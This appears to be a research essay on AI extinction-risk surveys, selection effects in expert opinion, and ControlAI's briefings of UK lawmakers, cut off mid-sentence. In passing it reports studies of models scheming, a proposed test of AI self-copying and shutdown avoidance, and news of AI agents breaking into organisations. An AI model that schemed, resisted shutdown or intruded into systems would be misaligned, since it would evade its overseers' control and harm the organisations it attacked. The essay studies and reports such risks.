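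Multiplying the size of a harm by its probability is a normal way to rank risks. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends it. Without a method like this, a hazard that has never killed anyone would always rank below one that has, and nobody would spend money on preventing nuclear meltdowns until one had happened.

The two sides of the comparison rest on very different evidence. Investigators count deaths in air crashes, but the 620,000 is an average over imagined futures, and the superforecasters thought there was about a 98% chance that AI would cause no catastrophe on this scale. Describing the risk as five crashes a day makes a small chance of an enormous disaster look like a steady, visible loss of life. The ratio also depends on the estimates, which differ by a factor of seven between the tournament's two groups.

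To answer the argument, though, a sceptic has to claim, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that nobody has grounds for any particular number, however low. Calling the estimates too high isn't enough. At 150 deaths a year, aviation would kill 11,250 people in 75 years, about the same as the expected deaths from a one in 700,000 chance of human extinction. If the superforecasters had overestimated every probability a hundredfold, the expected deaths from AI would still be about 40 times those from flying.

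The ratio also depends on how many flights a year AI is compared with. Noetel says a passenger has a 1 in 30 million risk of dying on a flight. On the lower estimate for AI, each person on Earth has about a 1 in 13,000 risk of dying from it in a year. AI would then be about 2,300 times as dangerous as taking one flight a year and 230 times as dangerous as taking ten.

None of these figures shows that Australians see less risk than experts. Respondents to the survey said how safe they expect AI to be made, while the forecasters estimated how safe it is. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying may think it falls far short. Other questions in the survey gave respondents a probability, so the answers show how much risk people would accept rather than how much they think there is. For example, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

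### How high a priority

A person who thinks disaster is unlikely may still want strict rules. In Pew's survey, both the US public and the experts were more likely to fear that the government would do too little to regulate AI than too much. Among the public, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% of the experts.

Most of the 933 Australians also wanted the government to act. When they had to choose, 74% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 26% that it would regulate too much. When asked which the government should put first, 72% chose managing risks over driving innovation. These forced choices don't show whether respondents would give up a hospital or a tax cut to pay for safer AI.

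Comparing AI with other dangers is a harder test of public concern. The Australian National University asked more than 12,000 people, in November 2024 and July 2025, how serious 15 threats would be over the next decade. The use of AI to attack Australian people and businesses ranked first in July, according to Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025). That threat involves hostile people using AI, which is easier to imagine than AI acting by itself. In the United States, however, Rethink Priorities found that people worried much less about AI than about nuclear weapons or climate change. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement put AI beside nuclear war, ranking it higher than the American public did.

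Specialists don't agree on priorities either. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to pick the three AI risks that most concerned them, only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Concentration of power came second, at 23.5%.

### Local officials in the United States

The public doesn't decide whether to regulate AI, and leaders may think differently. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials before and after the release of ChatGPT. The surveys received 524 responses in April and May 2022, and 504 in May and June 2023.

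| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall effect of AI up to 2100 will be negative or very negative | 35% | 55% |
| Overall effect will be positive or very positive | 37% | 22% |
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |

Across the two surveys, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected more misinformation, and 53% expected it to threaten US democracy. Their answers look more like the American public's than those of Pew's experts, although Pew asked different questions.

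In the survey, 52% of the officials also said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their position, while 30% said they would. This result fits García Martínez's impression that lawmakers know little about AI. Most officials (57%) thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so many may have seen no reason to prepare. But officials who felt poorly informed did not, as a group, assume that AI was harmless. Some may have been pessimistic because they felt uninformed.

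Hatz and colleagues can't say what caused the change between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, but they don't rule out other influences. If it was ChatGPT, officials might have become more pessimistic by using it, reading about it, or hearing worried people discuss it on television. Each would have different implications for the idea that contact with the technology produces concern.

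Republican and Democratic officials expected similar effects from AI, but Republicans were less likely to want the government to step in, even when they expected as much harm as Democrats did. A legislator's opposition to an AI bill is therefore poor evidence that they underestimate the danger.

The survey's findings about local officials, such as county commissioners, may not apply to technology ministers or bank boards. AI has also changed a lot since the officials answered in 2023, when they had not yet seen AI agents break into a company. The survey asked mostly about social harms such as surveillance, so an official could have sounded very worried without having thought about loss of control.

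### On which measures outsiders see less risk

The direction of the gap changes with the question, and some of the comparisons are much better than others:

| Measure | The public compared with experts | Quality of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in daily life | Sees more | Good: same questions, US, 2024; similar result in Germany |
| What AI can do | Expects less | Good: same questions, US, 2024; similar result in Germany |
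| A disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Thinks it less likely | Good: same question, 2026 |
| Human extinction | Higher than AI researchers, lower than AI safety researchers | Poor: different questions and years |
| Need for regulation | Much the same | Good: same questions, US, 2024 |

The evidence that outsiders underestimate AI risk is strongest for large disasters short of extinction. There is little such evidence for extinction, the risk that many people who make this claim most want leaders to worry about. Local officials, like the public, expect social harm, but Hatz and colleagues' results don't show whether a typical legislator or chief executive would answer the disaster question with 35% or 62%. Asking legislators and chief executives that question would test the claim far better than another poll about AI in daily life.

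## Whether immersion changes minds or worried people seek it out

AI safety researchers give much higher estimates of existential risk than AI researchers in general. Studying the dangers of AI may make people more worried about them, but the gap could be just as large if the work changed nobody's mind and people who were already worried were more likely to choose it.

### A worried field without any converts

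Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 are worried about AI. Of these, 40% go into AI safety, along with 3% of the other 900. The field then has 40 worried members and 27 unworried ones, so about 60% of its members are worried. Among the 933 people who stay out, 60 are worried, or about 6%. A survey would find worry more than nine times as common inside the field as outside it.

If worry instead had no influence on who joined, a field of 67 people would start with about seven worried members, and 33 of the other 60 would have to become worried through the work to reach the same 60%. Both histories would give the same result in a single survey. The worried share can also rise when people leave. If 13 of the 27 unworried members got bored and quit, it would reach 74% without anyone changing their mind.

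Self-selection can also make a profession less worried. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a good reason not to build it, so the engineers who do build it may be less worried than average, regardless of what they have learned.

Researchers would have to survey people before they joined and again later, including those who left, to separate selection from real change. They would also need a comparison group, because news about AI changes the opinions of people outside the field too. A lottery would be better still. If 200 people applied for 100 places on an AI safety course, the organisers could draw names at random and survey all 200 a year later. The winners and losers would have been about equally worried when they applied, so a large difference between them would probably come from the course. A parliament could do the same with a training programme that too many members wanted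 to join.

### An evening of arguments

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) questioned people before and after a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then talked with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

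About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 (61%) gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them.

| Familiarity with the subject beforehand | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Mean change, in percentage points |
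|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares also report a much larger rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, but this may overstate the change. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of two of them. The median could therefore jump 20 points if the middle respondent's estimate moved from just below 60% to just above it.

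Newcomers changed the most and became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate. Two lowered it, which is too few to show a trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the argument that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The experts may also have heard Soares's case many times before.

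The study shows that an hour of argument can change newcomers' answers, but it doesn't show that they learned anything true. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. No comparison group heard a sceptic, and a talk by Narayanan might have moved the same newcomers in the opposite direction. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher estimates. They interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but people merely charmed by a good speaker would also feel more certain. The second survey took place the same evening, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

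The audience was also unusually worried before Soares spoke. On a similar question in 2023, AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of attendees agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The gap between the audience and the university's own undergraduates was therefore about 53 points, and the talk added three more. The earlier surveys are two or three years older, and opinion may have shifted since. Even so, the audience's alarm is probably due far more to who chose to come than to what they heard.

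Before the talk, people who already knew a great deal about AI risk did not give significantly higher estimates than newcomers did. If studying the arguments steadily made people more worried, the well-read should have given higher estimates. However, selection may have hidden the difference. Newcomers who found the idea absurd had little reason to attend a talk on a book with that title, while well-read sceptics might have come to argue. The newcomers who attended would then have been more worried than most newcomers. It is also possible that a first encounter with the arguments raises people's estimates and further reading brings them back down. By the end of the evening, the people who had known least tended to give the highest estimates.

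### Headlines and short readings

Randomly assigning people to read about AI risk rules out the possibility that worried people sought the material out. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks. Others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would be similar across groups.

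The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Selection can't explain this, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. The effect was small, though, and on a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the 0.31-point increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. They also concede that their question about "capability" may have mixed up how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be.

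Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments mainly to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and job losses. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the result did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

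This evidence is about individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that it doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A legislator can add a new worry without giving up an old one, but a committee's time is limited, so discussing extinction risk can leave less time for biased hiring software.

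Short readings had no clear effect on AI experts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field gave each expert one of four passages at random. One, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI will not do what people intend. Another, by Bill Joy, warned about other technologies, and a third, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, a WIRED article, was about AI but did not mention extinction.

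Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly divided, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. Some readers were unimpressed, and one objected that a passage contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

### Eight weeks of debate

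Experts and superforecasters spent several months in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and were rewarded for sharing persuasive arguments, but the two groups' views on AI barely converged. This is some evidence against the possible objection that a headline or an evening talk is not immersion, and that people would change their minds if they spent weeks with the arguments.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this objection with a smaller, more intensive project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

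The study included 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. It also included 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts.

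| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
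| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

After about two working weeks of study, the typical sceptic's estimate had risen by 0.02 percentage points. The concerned group moved further, with six people lowering their estimates and nobody raising theirs. But the debate doesn't seem to have caused most of that change. Three of the six said they were encouraged by how policymakers and the public had reacted to the risk that spring, after the release of GPT-4. Without a comparison group, a change caused by the news could easily be mistaken for an effect of the project.

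Both the sceptics and the concerned group expected AI to outperform people at nearly all valuable mental work this century, so a leader could share that expectation and still agree with either group. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species had often been fatal for others, such as large mammals.

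These 22 people were probably harder to persuade than most. Rosenberg and colleagues chose them because they disagreed strongly and could defend their views, whereas a minister who has never considered the question may be more like the newcomers at Harvard. In other fields, researchers who collaborate with their opponents also seldom give up their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked such scholars whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

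The sceptics could also want governments to address the problem despite their low estimates. One said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. An advocate who spent months trying to raise such a person's estimate might do little to change the policies that person supported.

### What might have moved them

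The sceptics mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments, but said they would respond to real evidence of dangerous abilities. One of the best test questions the project found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a report would make the sceptics more worried, and the concerned group would worry less if none appeared. Averaged over both outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

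That is only about 5% of the disagreement, and it was one of the best of about 250 ideas. Still, it suggests that demonstrations could persuade some people whom arguments don't, though a sceptic would probably trust an independent test more than an advocate's demonstration.

Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants trusted their peers' reasoning and would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, though it could be simple conformity. If leaders think the same way, a respected colleague's change of mind may affect them more than their own study.

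Some of the disagreement may have little to do with AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the 2022 tournament, reports that people who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risk. Learning how language models work would not make someone more afraid of nuclear war, but general pessimism could explain both fears, and might also lead someone to a career in preventing disasters. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* adds that experts and superforecasters agreed where they had clear past data and disagreed about things that had never happened.

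By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

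This seems to favour the more worried group, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on 38 short-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw. The questions covered energy and weapons as well as AI, so the result doesn't show whether the best forecasters of AI in particular were more worried.

### Using the tools

People who use AI more tend to think better of it. In a survey reported in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most people who did not use generative AI had a low opinion of both its abilities and its impact. Users were overwhelmingly positive about both, whether or not they called themselves proficient. Only 6.5% of participants were non-users, but the paper cites earlier research in which frequent users also trusted the technology more and saw less risk in it.

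If using AI caused these opinions, that would support only half of the claim about leaders. Asking leaders to use AI might correct a low opinion of its abilities, as García Martínez would hope, but it would also make them like AI more.

People's attitudes to AI may also affect whether they use it. Those who dislike AI may avoid it, and those who try it and get bad results may stop. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) treats worry as a possible cause of use, predicting how often people use generative AI from their concern about its effects on society. Selection would then work as it does in the worried field, but in the opposite direction. If 60% of people who feel relaxed about AI use it every week and only 20% of worried people do, weekly users will be calmer on average than other people, even if using AI has never reassured anyone.

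A further problem is that studies of "AI literacy" often have to rely on people's opinion of their own knowledge. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* asks respondents how well they understand AI and whether they could explain it. A confident person may give the same answer as a knowledgeable one. Confidence could also make a person more willing to use a new tool and less nervous about it.

An experiment in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) offers a more specific reason why contact with a chatbot might be calming. The researchers gave 1,256 people financial advice from an AI system and varied how human it seemed. People who found the system more human-like tended to trust it more for its apparent competence and warmth, and those who trusted it more saw less risk in following its advice.

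Reani and colleagues found that participants who knew little about finance saw a more human-like chatbot adviser as more competent and therefore less risky, while those who knew a lot saw it as riskier. A minister who chats with a friendly assistant about an unfamiliar subject is in the novices' position, and could be reassured by its manner alone. But the study measured fear of losing money on bad advice, and someone could trust a chatbot's investment tips completely and still worry that a future system will escape human control.

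The local US officials who became more pessimistic after ChatGPT appeared are a counterexample to the idea that new AI tools reassure people, but it isn't clear whether they had used it themselves. A better test would be to give a random half of a group of legislators the best available model for a month, then ask the whole group the same questions about catastrophe and loss of control.

### Knowledge from inside the field

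Field examined whether people who know more about AI safety worry more. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. He asked how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

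Experts who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Similarly, 15% of experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't. The most concerned experts, however, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

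Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion, though, and there are at least three ways to explain it:

- Experts learned about AI safety and became worried.
- Experts were already worried, so they read about AI safety.
- Experts joined a social circle or a programme where people both knew the terms and shared the worry.

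The choice of terms makes the third explanation more plausible. Yudkowsky introduced "coherent extrapolated volition", another term on the list, in 2004 at the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Only 8% of the experts knew it well or fairly well. Those who did have probably spent time among people who worry about AI. They are therefore more likely to be worried themselves, but probably few became worried by learning the term.

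The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship to which Field belonged. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Some of the link between knowledge and worry could come from this small group. Only the randomly assigned readings in the survey tested whether learning causes worry. They had no clear effect, although reading one passage is very different from knowing a field.

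The results also show that an expert can be both sceptical and concerned. Of the experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, and either side of a parliamentary debate could quote these experts accurately.

Kestin and Soares point out that selection may also bias AI researchers' estimates downwards. People choose careers in AI partly because they expect it to go well, and researchers used to solving technical problems may assume they can solve this one too. If so, the calm majority of AI researchers is no more neutral a benchmark than the worried minority in AI safety.

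### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton began working on neural networks in the 1970s and Yoshua Bengio in the 1980s, and both became publicly alarmed about AI in 2023. Since they can't have entered the field because they feared it would end humanity, they are the best-known evidence against a pure selection effect. They also show that people can work on AI for decades without becoming alarmed.

Hinton said that the new language models had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had previously thought this was at least 30 to 50 years away. In an interview with MIT Technology Review that month, he compared the models with the brain. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest models had perhaps a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any one person. He concluded that the models might have a better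 way of learning than the brain does. Many identical copies of a digital model can also study different things and then share everything they learn with each other, which people can't do.

This is a technical argument, and it took a lifetime of comparing artificial networks with brains to see its force as Hinton did. A minister could follow it in five minutes but would have no old theory to abandon. The argument is also mainly about how capable AI may become. Whether a more capable system would harm people depends on its goals and on human control, and Hinton's experience with neural networks gives him less of an advantage on those questions.

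Bengio gave more weight to psychology in explaining his change of view. He has said he knew the arguments for years, including those in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, but did not take them seriously enough until ChatGPT made human-level AI seem much closer. He admitted he had wanted to feel good about his own research, and said that thinking about the future of his children and grandson helped him face the danger.

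If Bengio is right about himself, working in the field had made the risk harder for him to see, because he had a personal stake in the work. He knew the arguments, but he wasn't alarmed until he saw something that contradicted his expectations. People are not always reliable witnesses to why they changed their minds, but both men described being surprised, rather than gradually learning more until they became afraid.

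Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He had a similar education and saw the same models, but according to Field, he considers the probability of an AI catastrophe effectively zero. Three people can't show how often immersion leads to alarm. Famous cases are also a selected sample, because the press covers a pioneer who quits Google to warn the world, while a professor who reads about extinction for a year and decides not to worry usually tells nobody outside the department.

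## One-to-one briefings of lawmakers

Hinton and Bengio had worked on AI for decades when they changed their minds about its risks. A member of parliament who first hears in a briefing that AI could cause human extinction may have less than an hour to think about it, and the person briefing them wants them to agree. A member who leaves worried may have learned something true about AI, or may only have been persuaded by a good advocate.

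### Four signs that a briefing informs people

The most direct way to tell whether a briefing has improved lawmakers' knowledge is to ask them the same few factual questions about AI before and after it. Some of the questions should have reassuring answers, because otherwise a lawmaker could get full marks by always assuming the worst.

A briefing should also include the opposing case, preferably presented by someone who believes it. A lawmaker who has heard only the argument that AI might escape human control doesn't know how a well-informed sceptic would answer it, and so can't judge how strong it is.

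The effects of a briefing should also last. A member who merely liked the speaker may forget the argument within weeks, so someone would have to ask members for their views again months later. Public promises make those later answers harder to interpret, because a promise can keep a politician committed to a position they no longer believe in.

Finally, learning the facts should make some members more worried and others less, because they start with different mistakes. A member who thinks of AI as a tool for generating recipes should worry more after learning what the best models can do, while one who thinks today's chatbots are already plotting against humanity should worry less. If everyone's view changes the way the presenter hoped, persuasion is a likely explanation, unless they all started out too calm.

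The Harvard book talk had some of these signs. The interviewer raised counterarguments and a few people lowered their estimates, but nobody tested what the audience had learned or surveyed them again later.

### How ControlAI briefs a lawmaker

ControlAI had no contacts in the UK Parliament when it started its campaign in late 2024. García Martínez found that she could reach more people by writing to members cold than by approaching only those with an interest in AI. When members didn't reply, she wrote again, and some thanked her for it. At the end of each meeting, she tries to ask which colleague she should contact next.

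A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two of ControlAI's staff usually attend. Before making any argument, García Martínez shows the member the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and the list of people who signed it. If she made the claim that AI could wipe out humanity herself, the member would ask how, and she would have to prove it without any authority of her own. Members scan the page and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates signed. She tells those who are startled that she once felt the same and asked herself what lay behind the concern, and then she begins to explain it.

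Non-specialists rely on experts for much of what they know, so the list is a fair reason to take a strange idea seriously for 45 minutes. But it doesn't show how many experts disagree. A member might conclude that most AI researchers consider extinction the main danger, when only about 3% of those in the University College London survey named it as their greatest worry. In another survey, about 38% to 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A page with both results would be more informative than the list and take no longer to read.

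García Martínez next explains how developers train AI, and quotes Dario Amodei's guess that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. The explanation of training is probably the part of the briefing most likely to leave a member with knowledge that somebody could test. She brings up troubling behaviour only after this, citing work such as experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models, on whether leading models can scheme.

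She then compares AI with other high-risk industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its maximum expected load, drug companies must complete several phases of trials, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. She argues that if AI is comparable, it should also face strict safety standards. An opponent has to claim that the other industries' standards are excessive or that AI is too different from those industries.

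The better objection to comparing AI with bridges and aircraft is that engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, but nobody has an agreed test that would show a general-purpose AI model to be safe. García Martínez could reply that this is a good reason not to build more powerful models yet. A critic could answer that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and that she should argue for a ban openly. ControlAI does want to ban superintelligence, but the comparison can only persuade a member to support safety tests.

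The meeting ends with a request for public support. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier. The main one is to sign ControlAI's UK statement, which has three parts:

1. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.
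2. It asserts that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".
3. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems.

García Martínez recommends keeping about 80% of a pitch the same, experimenting with the rest, and seeing what resonates. After a hundred meetings, this should make the pitch more convincing, whether or not it also becomes more accurate. But she tells advocates never to lie or change their message for different parties, and ControlAI kept the word "extinction" even though staffers and MPs predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing it.

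Members can object, and she describes replies to the most common objections. When they suspect chief executives of hype, for example, she points to Hinton and to employees who gave up shares to speak out. LeCun or Narayanan would have an answer to her reply, but a member who thinks of an objection on the spot is unlikely to. The pitch, as she describes it, doesn't include the sceptics' case as a sceptic would put it.

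### Results in the UK

The figures below come from García Martínez, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, and an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 parliamentarians briefed; one in three gave public support when asked |
| December 2025 | More than 100 supporters |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians and 14 with staff only |
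| 5 May 2026 | 125 supporters and more than 160 meetings; a conversion rate of about 48.5% |
| August 2026 | "Over 125" supporters |

The conversion rate is the share of members who signed after a meeting, among those who did not already support the campaign. It excludes members who signed by email or before their meeting began. If all 160 meetings were with new people, a rate of 48.5% would mean about 78 signatures, and the other 47, more than a third of the total, would have come from people who signed without a briefing. This estimate is rough because some meetings were follow-ups and others may have included several members.

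Some of these supporters probably followed their colleagues. García Martínez says the first ten were the hardest to get, and that support grew steadily until there were 40 or 50. After that, supporters introduced her to other members, who found it easier to sign once people they trusted had done so. Constituents also sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, and lgonza attributes five to ten signatures to those emails. Following a trusted colleague may be sensible, but a signature obtained that way is weak evidence of what the member learned. Members following their colleagues could also help explain why the conversion rate rose from a third to nearly a half.

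ControlAI gained about 100 supporters in its first year, or roughly eight a month, and about 25 in the next five months, or five a month. The total had hardly moved by 30 July, when Fortune (2026) also reported more than 125. These figures don't support García Martínez's claim in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

But the supporters became more active. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates that touched on superintelligence, one of them about an international moratorium. On 18 March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a large-scale failure of critical infrastructure. Lord Clement-Jones, another supporter, later proposed a similar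 "kill switch" in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea.

On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had written it, so Sobel's small staff did not have to. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled a second reading for 13 November, but bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

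The letter is some evidence that the campaign's effects last. In May, ControlAI had 93 supporters in the House of Commons and House of Lords, and the letter demanded much more than the statement they had signed. If most of the letter's 70 signatories were earlier supporters, their commitment lasted for months and grew. John McDonnell, a Labour MP, signed both the statement and the letter. ControlAI has published the letter and its list of supporters, so readers can check how many of the others did too.

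But the news might have led members to sign the letter even if they had never met anyone from ControlAI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic had then admitted that its own models had compromised three organisations, and Coxon made his accusations in the week of the letter. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) presents Sobel's bill as following these incidents.

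### What a signature measures

A signature shows that a politician was willing to be publicly associated with a statement. The first part of the UK statement accurately reports what other people have said, and the third repeats a promise by the governing party. A member who mainly wanted rules against deepfakes could accept those two parts and sign without thinking hard about the second part. A government minister might believe the whole statement but refuse to sign it because it is a public demand on their own government.

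American politicians have another reason to keep quiet if a briefing convinces them. García Martínez reports that technology companies and investors were raising up to $200 million before the 2026 midterm elections to unseat politicians who did not sufficiently support AI development.

The conversion rate also can't show whether a briefing made some members less worried, because ControlAI counts only those who sign. A member who arrived worried and left reassured would count the same as one who never changed their mind, or one who found the extinction argument plausible but opposed regulation. Asking each member to estimate the probability of extinction at the start and end of the meeting would take about a minute and distinguish these cases.

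ControlAI supplied these figures itself, and they cover only people who agreed to meet its staff. The 125 supporters are about 9% of the roughly 1,400 UK parliamentarians. Even if each of the 160 meetings was with a different member, ControlAI had met only about 11% of them. Those it had not met may be less interested or more sceptical. The supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, who presumably already knew a good deal about the subject.

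In a post about ControlAI's results, Andrea (2026) says its staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard of the risks of superintelligence but support the campaign by the end of the meeting. ControlAI regards this as a success. The lawmakers may well have learned something, but they would have had no chance to check it or ask anyone who disagreed before committing publicly.

Writing an article in one's own name is better evidence of understanding. García Martínez wants members to be able to explain the issue to constituents in their own words, and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the House of Lords, does so in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He argues that companies feel forced to race because their competitors are racing, and that military powers could lose control of their own weapons. But much of his case that the danger is real consists of warnings from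 authorities, including the UK's AI Security Institute, Amodei and the head of MI5. It also isn't clear whether ControlAI had briefed him.

### A comparison with other campaigns

The assessment by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and calls it among the fastest and most efficient they found. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

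Their own numbers allow a rough check:

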